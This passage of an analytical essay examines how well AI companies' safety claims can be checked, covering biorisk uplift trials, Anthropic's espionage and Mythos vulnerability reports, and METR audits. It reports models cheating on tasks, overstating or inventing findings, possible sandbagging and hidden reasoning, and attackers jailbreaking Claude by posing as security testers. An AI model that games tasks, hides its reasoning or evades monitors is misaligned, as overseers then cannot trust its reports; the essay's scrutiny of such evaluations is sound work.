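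The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. A non-significant result would therefore occur 64% of the time if models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they had no effect. The likelihood ratio is:

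0.95 / 0.64 ≈ 1.5

A reader who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should end up only about 60% confident that there was no effect. The trial is better evidence against a tripling of the odds, which it had a 73% chance of detecting. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.27, or about 3.5, so a reader who initially thought no effect and a tripling equally likely should end up 78% confident in no effect.

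Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that an AI model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. That range is compatible with no effect or with a moderately large one.

Outsiders can inspect more of this trial than of any company's. The researchers registered their plan in advance and published it with their statistical plan and analysis code. Readers can see, for instance, that the researchers lowered the threshold for success on one task after the trial, but before they knew which participants had used a model. The paper's data statement lists these plans but not the participants' conversations with the models. The trial was not wholly separate from the industry, since the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped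 fund it and AI companies' staff helped design it.

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reported very different results for tasks done on computers. Novices with LLMs did significantly better than novices with only the internet, and on some tasks they did better than experts.

The two findings are compatible. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong, and the models in that trial often gave incorrect details for one of the harder tasks. A company that reports only written test results may therefore overstate what a novice could do in practice. But the gap between test results and practice may narrow as models improve and people become better at using them.

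### How well the 2023 claim has held up

Anthropic called the effects of 2023 models "likely small", which looks about right. Neither RAND nor OpenAI could distinguish a model's effect from zero, though their studies were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

The forecast is harder to judge. In July 2023, Amodei described a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, or between July 2025 and July 2026. Active Site's trial began just before that period, and the models of mid-2025 plainly did not fill in all the pieces for the novices who took part. Of the 77 participants given access to the models, 73 failed to complete the core tasks, although the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials. But models improved a good deal during the following year, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the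 worst case. The result also applies only to novices. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that the danger depends on whom the tools help most, and a trained biologist might gain more from a model than a beginner does.

Both of Anthropic's statements also applied only if developers did nothing to reduce the risk. Companies have since added safeguards to their strongest models, so the absence of an AI-assisted attack would not show that the forecast was wrong. The closest available test is a trial with the safeguards removed, and Anthropic's own trials found growing uplift on written plans. These results support the direction of the forecast, but not its strongest version.

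None of this supplies the evidence that was missing in 2023. A trial of Claude Opus 4 provides no information about what the experts saw in an older model. Even a very large effect in a future trial would not show that 150 hours of red teaming without a comparison group were a sound basis for predicting it. Researchers who relied on the claim in 2023 could not tell how strong Anthropic's evidence was. RAND's result does not show that Anthropic's experts were mistaken, either, because they had tested a different model version in a different way.

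A forecast that comes true gives some reason to trust the forecaster next time. The reason is modest here because many people expected AI models to become much better at science, so a company with no special evidence might have made a similar prediction.

### Would publication have helped attackers?

Anthropic had a serious reason for secrecy. An attacker could use a transcript in which a model correctly explains a difficult step, or a list of the steps that experts consider hardest. Even a table of the areas where a model is most reliable would help an attacker decide what to ask it, and none of this material could be withdrawn once it was public.

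A biosecurity researcher replied to 1a3orn that people who work on these risks have often formed their views partly from facts they cannot safely share, and that outsiders who ignore this will misunderstand them. The researcher admitted that, because of this secrecy, someone who has misread a dangerous example may never meet a critic who could correct the mistake. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for new laws on the basis of secret evidence should be unusually open about the rest of its reasoning and should pay informed opponents to examine it.

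Anthropic left out some details that would have been no use to an attacker, such as the number of experts, the name of the model and a definition of "small". The most important of these was whether anyone had attempted the tasks with the internet alone. Within about six months, OpenAI and RAND published comparisons with people using only the internet, without printing any dangerous answers. Active Site avoided much of the risk of publishing by choosing harmless tasks that require similar skills, and an advisory board of security and virology experts approved the release.

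Anthropic could also have asked one of the officials it briefed to state publicly whether the evidence supported the claim. That statement would have revealed nothing about biology, and Seger and colleagues could then have cited an independent opinion. The STREAM reporting standard later recommended much the same arrangement.

Anthropic's commercial interests do not show whether it was exaggerating. The warning supported restrictions that would have heavily burdened developers of open-weight models, some of whom competed with Anthropic. But Amodei also asked for mandatory safety tests that would have applied to Anthropic, and accepted that they might slow AI development substantially.

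Secrecy of this kind can also make the danger look smaller than it is, because researchers can safely publish a study in which a model failed to help anyone but may have to withhold one in which it helped a great deal. Researchers could limit this bias by publicly registering each trial before it begins, so that readers would notice when a result never appeared.

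## Hacking claims whose evidence was to be published later

Unlike instructions for making a weapon, a software flaw loses most of its danger once users install a fix, so a company that finds flaws can keep the details secret for a few months and then publish them. Anthropic promised to do this in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. When it announced in November 2025 that Claude had done most of the work in a real espionage campaign, it gave no date for publishing the evidence.

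### The espionage campaign

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, in mid-September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes this to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences.

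According to Anthropic, the AI did "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently", while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic based the figure on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not say what it had counted. The report gives an example in which Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share would lie between these two figures:

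60 / (60 + 10) = 86% and 240 / (240 + 2) = 99%

If automation is measured by the share of requests sent without human help, even an old-fashioned scanning program would score close to 100%, because it sends thousands of requests on its own. Claude's share of the total effort might be much lower, since the attackers had built the software that directed it. Anthropic could see only their use of Claude, not the hours they spent on other work.

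Anthropic described each stage of the campaign but published no logs, prompts or technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records. It said it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate, so some outsiders may have seen more.

Security researchers objected within days. Kevin Beaumont criticised the complete lack of indicators. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Tentler's objection is weaker, because Anthropic reported that most of the break-ins failed and that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Beaumont's is harder to answer. The attackers relied mostly on existing open-source tools, so the novelty lay in how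 much Claude had done by itself, which outsiders could not check.

The claim also grew as people repeated it, beginning with Anthropic. Anthropic's web summary of the report omits the word "tactical" and describes the AI as performing 80–90% "of the campaign". The law firm Paul, Weiss told its clients that Claude had executed 80 to 90% of "the operation". A day after the announcement, *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) put the AI's share at "up to 90% of intrusion activity". People chose the targets and built the attack software, which are both part of a campaign, so the shortened versions claim more than the report does.

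The web summary also said at first that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The original number overstated the pace of the attack by a factor of hundreds or more, and that pace was one of Anthropic's grounds for the 80 to 90% figure.

### Thousands of flaws and a few examples

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it generally. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, received access so they could fix their software before other developers built similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after this programme, says the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Later, the same page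 mentions thousands of flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser", which a hurried reader could take to mean thousands in each.

Outsiders could inspect very few of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview reported. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) withheld the details of more than 99% of them because they had not yet been fixed. It explained a handful, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For the rest, it relied on a sample of 198 reports checked by hired experts, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. If that rate held for the remaining findings, the model would have found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

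Carlini and colleagues admitted some of their claims were hard to verify. They promised to publish the withheld reports they had mentioned within 135 days of notifying the software's developers, and they posted digital fingerprints of the documents so they could later prove the documents had existed in April. Anthropic separately promised a public report on the whole programme within 90 days, by 6 July.

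### How quickly people acted on the claim

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks on the day of the announcement to warn them about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television. Officials can reasonably pass on a warning before anyone has proved it, and many of the bankers were already in Washington. Anthropic had also been talking to the government about the model, so officials may have known more than the public did.

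Commentators had less excuse for certainty. On 8 April, the analysts Ashley and Montenegro (2026) declared in the subtitle of *Anthropic Glasswing* that AI detection of vulnerabilities "Has Crossed a Threshold". *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, started from Anthropic's internal "finding" that the model worked at a scale and speed beyond any existing tool or human effort. This is a type 3 statement on Latour and Woolgar's scale because it still names the company as the source. Readers can't tell from it that nobody else had checked the finding.

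The British government sought to check the claims through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which had early access and has given models the same kinds of hacking exercise since 2023. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the simulation had no active defenders.

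Some readers drew stronger conclusions from the results than AISI had. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), on Simon Willison's Weblog, presented them as support for Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at identifying vulnerabilities. But AISI had used exercises with planted weaknesses, which provide little evidence of how many unknown flaws a model can find in real software. A headline in the trade magazine Computing put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, although AISI's post does not use the word.

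### The charge of marketing

Sceptics pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to sell also promotes it. Sam Altman, who ran Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI soon announced that it too was keeping a hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* called the security story "ALL marketing and basically no evidence".

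The same post made a more useful criticism of one of Anthropic's most quoted results. Mythos Preview had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had managed only two in several hundred attempts. But Opus 4.6 had found those flaws, and the test ran without some of the browser's main defences. Carlini and colleagues had disclosed both facts, the second in a footnote. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at using known flaws, but not that it was better at finding them or could break into a fully protected browser.

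Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and David Lie were more sympathetic in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but compared its examples to a "highlight reel" and wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that were not there. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, and the model may be much less dangerous than its best results suggest.

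Anthropic replied that publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Security researchers have long given developers about 90 days to fix a problem before describing it in public, and often another 45 days for users to install the fix. This is a strong reason to withhold the flaws, but it does not apply to the false-alarm rate, which would not help an attacker. Anthropic published such a rate six weeks later, along with a count of its findings.

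### What the count shows

The count covers open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the first totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated the totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
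| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |

The top row is the least informative because it includes every crash or suspicion a model produced, before anyone checked it. The November totals also combine the work of several Claude models, so readers cannot tell from them how much Mythos Preview found by itself.

Anthropic's update of 22 May gives the best test of the original claim. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws (90.6%) and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had suggested (62.4%). If the same share held for the rest, there would be:

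6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,900 serious flaws

So reviewers had confirmed about a thousand serious flaws, and "thousands" was still a projection for open-source software, although a reasonable one. The 62.4% is also well below what the 198 reports in April had led readers to expect. Anthropic's partners counted more than ten thousand further high-severity or critical flaws in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 and considered 400 of them serious. The partners had free use of the model and Anthropic's publicity, but they had little reason to invent flaws because they had to repair what they found.

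By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them to be real. This largely answers Schneier and Lie's question for those findings. More than 31,000 others had not been reviewed by the firms, and a smaller share of those could be real because Anthropic puts the most serious findings first.

Maintainers judged the flaws less severe than the hired firms did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's records nearly five months after the launch. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% either rating. Anthropic says maintainers often apply rules specific to their own project, which may explain part of the difference. Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary gave 421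 fixed flaws, but its detailed list contained only 202, along with 245 withdrawn entries. Even so, Garrity considered AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws.

The details are slowly becoming public. By November, Anthropic's page listed 95 flaws that have entries in the main international register of vulnerabilities, so any specialist can examine them. In April, Carlini and colleagues described a flaw in a program for running virtual machines but did not name the program. The November list includes a flaw that fits their description in Firecracker, a program of that kind.

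The claim about every major operating system and browser is only partly confirmed. The public entries include flaws in Linux and FreeBSD, and Mozilla has confirmed the claim for Firefox. The count excludes closed-source systems such as Windows, so the public still depends on Anthropic and the companies that make those systems for information about them.

### Better at finding flaws, or at using them?

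Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and building working attacks from them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence on each skill in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can build attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's claim about building attacks has held up well.

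A second round of tests supports the same conclusion. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation that had defeated every earlier model. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Some people compared GPT-5.5 with that older version and concluded that the two companies' models were about equal.

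The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations had published, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search. The security company AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws in Anthropic's examples. That result is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program.

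The maintainers of a program called curl had already searched it with several other AI tools, which allows a rare comparison with Mythos Preview. The model reported five flaws, and the maintainers accepted one, which was of low severity. Their leader, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more than the earlier tools had. Those tools may have left few flaws to find.

By June, Schneier was complaining that it had become "common wisdom" that Mythos found flaws better than other models, a claim he called "just not true". The evidence better supports Epoch AI's more cautious conclusion that the size of any improvement was uncertain, and that the model's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

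### Was the model too dangerous to release?

Nobody can check this part of the announcement directly, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. Later events provide only indirect evidence. Within about two weeks, someone outside the approved group gained access, which a security expert told Fortune (2026) was bound to happen when thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly without causing a disaster, but Epoch AI considers it much worse than Anthropic's model at building attacks. In June, Anthropic publicly released a slightly stronger model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse. That release is consistent with Anthropic's original explanation that it was waiting for better safeguards, but also with the company having used the delay to attract attention.

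### Why a date matters

In June, flyingpenguin's sceptical blog post *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised readers to postpone any decision that depended on the Mythos claim until 6 July, the date by which Anthropic had promised its report. Critics could not give similar advice about the espionage campaign, because Anthropic had not promised to publish anything further about it.

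A promised date doesn't guarantee good evidence. Anthropic counts the flaws itself, and Garrity found mistakes in the count. Later disclosure also doesn't help people who have already acted, and the banks and many companies had acted before the first figures came out. But the promise gave critics something specific to look for. Each fix also leaves a public record that Anthropic doesn't control, because maintainers decide whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. So outsiders could learn that the model's severity ratings were too high, that most of the flaws reviewers examined were real, and that the case for a leap was much stronger for building attacks than for finding flaws.

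The figure of 80 to 90% has no such test. AISI's experiments make a largely automated attack more believable, since Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps without human help. But that model came out months after the espionage campaign, and its laboratory results are not evidence of what an older model did for a particular group of spies. Anthropic did not define "tactical work", so even someone with the complete logs could not tell whether the percentage was right. It could have made the figure checkable by defining the term and promising to publish its tally and the technical indicators once the victims had secured their systems.

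## What third-party auditors check and what they take on trust

Some evidence about AI models will probably never become public, because publishing it would expose customers or reveal a company's methods to its rivals. A third-party auditor with confidential access can examine such evidence and publish its conclusions. Auditors test models, review developers' own safety arguments, and assess how whole companies build and use AI. METR has done all three and describes the conditions it works under in unusual detail, so its reports give a good idea of how much an auditor checks and how much it accepts on a company's word.

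### Testing a model

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on tests of particular models, going back to March 2023. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models that METR tested on its own.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over about two weeks in November 2025. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions the next day. OpenAI had answered the most critical parts by 10 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing and said that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected all its published results after that warning, except those it labelled as coming from an early version. It sent OpenAI a draft two days after the warning and published the report on 19 November.

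METR's staff could still check a good deal themselves. They gave the model software tasks whose difficulty they had estimated from the time skilled people need, and they looked for cheating. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and staff who read those runs confirmed cheating in 14. When those 14 were counted as failures, the length of task the model could complete with a 50% success rate fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. A separate search for reasoning that suggested the model was underperforming on purpose flagged seven runs, all false alarms. In earlier work, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of such reasoning, so it could have missed a real one.

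To draw a conclusion about risk from these results, METR had to assume several things that only OpenAI could confirm. The table lists each assumption, METR's summary of OpenAI's statements about it, and METR's own evidence.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI stated | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not made the test results misleading | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | 81 transcripts with no sign of deliberate underperformance |
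| The model was not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | Its abilities fitted the trend for its training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect GPT-5's reasoning to be less monitorable than METR would assume | A test score in line with the trend |
| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted the results, and OpenAI had shared any method known to improve performance drastically | Two other software set-ups, which both seemed to perform worse |
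| The model had no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage testing, safety or security inside OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or testing work, or let it do security-critical work without some human oversight | None described |
| METR's six-month forecast used reasonable assumptions | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The trend in METR's past measurements |

METR wrote that it had "not independently verified" these statements and assumed they were true. Its own tests mostly measured what the model could do. It could check very little about how OpenAI had trained the model, and apparently nothing about how OpenAI used it internally.

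Several of the statements cover only what OpenAI knew at the time. A company can truthfully report no "known" evidence of a problem if nobody has looked for one. OpenAI found its accidental chain-of-thought grading only after building a tool to search for it. In its review of OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research does not name GPT-5.1-Codex-Max among the affected models, which neither contradicts nor confirms the 2025 assurance.

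The statement about monitorability refers to GPT-5, although METR was testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The line may be left over from the GPT-5 checklist, but OpenAI's exact words do not cover the model METR tested.

Outsiders rarely see the exact wording of a company's assurances. OpenAI also reviewed METR's GPT-5 report before publication, and Lucas Sato of METR later listed on LessWrong what METR had redacted: further details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. But anyone who wants to test an assurance later needs to know exactly what the company promised. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

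In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR more information, including updated answers to its questions and the raw reasoning of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but kept the right to approve METR's text. METR caught this model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The length of task the model could complete half the time was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and judged the model's abilities partly from the general trend and from scores that OpenAI had shared. It also warned that tests before release cannot show whether training is teaching models to evade monitoring, because answering that question requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

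### Reviewing a company's own argument

In a review, the developer argues that its model is safe and the auditor looks for weaknesses in the argument. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines in detail Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic made three main claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable on highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

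METR worked on the review from 20 August to late October 2025. It read the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

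Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions according to four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

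METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, and how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic added a note to the public report saying it had shared this information, but METR could not directly verify the compute estimates.

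METR then rated 16 claims from the report. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR rated no flaws "critical", meaning serious enough to make it disagree significantly with the main conclusion.

METR's main disagreement was about reasoning that a model never writes down. Opus 4 might have learned to act on a misaligned goal by something like instinct, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning such goals, and its chain of thought would then look harmless. It might also recognise a test without writing that down, which would weaken the evidence from the alignment tests that Anthropic relied on heavily. Anthropic had also not explained how hard it would be for the model to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of later models. METR still agreed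 that the risk was low, mostly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had not behaved this way.

These ratings apply to a report that METR had helped improve. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant, partly because Anthropic had revised its text. Such revisions improve the company's argument but make it harder for readers to judge how well the company reasons without help. METR addressed this in 2026 by publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised texts and recommending that people read the review of the original.

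METR's follow-up questions led to the most important correction. Anthropic had first answered on METR's checklist that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had asked for details on only five subjects, so one changed answer is not enough to estimate an error rate. But it is a reason to be cautious about unverified checklists, such as the one METR accepted from OpenAI the following month.

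METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, so that it could look for misrepresentations. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so it published the questions.

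### Assessing a whole company

Because companies also use models they have not released, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined companies instead of single products. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided how much of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four, using the information the companies had approved.

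The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft one week before its planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than it had in its tests for OpenAI.

Any company could still leave the project silently at any point before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that started. Milgrom's skeptical buyer could not penalise a company for withdrawing without knowing it had taken part. METR said it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies, and some might have refused to join otherwise.

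Participants could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only when it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without a note.

METR itself sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out claims one cannot defend is normal good practice, but if an auditor is stricter about unflattering claims than flattering ones, its report will make companies look somewhat better than the evidence warrants. METR disclosed these choices, stood by its conclusions, and called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

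From August to October 2026, METR carried out a longer assessment of one company, Anthropic, to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, although the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

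According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for this estimate, because it could help other developers advance faster. This time METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings.

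An auditor who sees the private version of a document can also tell the public when the published version sounds more certain. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

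The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such measurements to decide whether its models have reached an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but concludes that the models had plausibly crossed that threshold.

METR has also tested some companies' internal safeguards directly. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In the other, employees of METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. An auditor who gets past a monitor has shown a weakness without relying on the company's word, but a failed attack would not prove that the monitor was sound.

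### How an audit strengthens an unverified claim

An auditor may accept a company's conclusion but reject its argument. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The report relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

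METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Anthropic's report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Reporting only that METR agreed would be correct, but most readers would wrongly infer that METR had found Anthropic's argument convincing.

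In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it could not have justified the decision.

Leaving out an auditor's assumptions can also make a conclusion look more reliable than it is. OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max include eight assertions of fact, besides the confidential information about forecasts. Suppose that each has a 97% chance of being true and that the chances are independent. The chance that all eight are true is:

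0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

Suppose also that the auditor's conclusion is 98% likely to be right if all eight are true and 80% likely to be right if any of them is false. Its overall reliability is then:

(0.78 × 0.98) + (0.22 × 0.80) ≈ 0.94

A reader who thinks the auditor verified every statement will expect a 2% chance of error, when the real chance is about 6%. These numbers are invented, and one company's mistakes are probably not independent. If mistakes tend to occur together, it is more likely that all eight statements are true, but also more likely that several are false.

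A company can cite an audit that relied partly on information the company supplied. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card has a section on METR's evaluation, which drew partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. A reader who finds the same reassuring conclusion in the system card and METR's report may count them as two independent sources, although some of the evidence in both came from OpenAI.

Auditors sometimes leave out qualifications to their own claims. In its June 2026 summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed "refraining from training against the chain of thought" among OpenAI's good safety practices. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models. METR may have meant that OpenAI's policy is to avoid such training. The new model's fairly open misbehaviour also suggests that it had not learned to hide everything. But the summary does not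 mention the accidents or whether METR had checked the new model's training, so a reader could easily take the phrase as an audited finding.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report such conditions. An audit card would describe the auditor, the evaluation's scope and methods, the auditor's access, the safeguards for the integrity of the process, and the arrangements for reviewing the results. Staufer and colleagues found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access the auditors had.

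METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already contains much of this information, including a dated record of its access. Audit cards would therefore help most with reports from less careful auditors, because readers could see at once what was missing. They would do less to stop people from repeating a conclusion without its conditions, since a newsletter can leave out the card too. An auditor can make that harder by putting the condition in the conclusion, such as "If OpenAI's statements about training are true, the risk is low."

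### Grading the depth of an audit

In their January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 covers time-limited audits of particular systems. Level 4 involves continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

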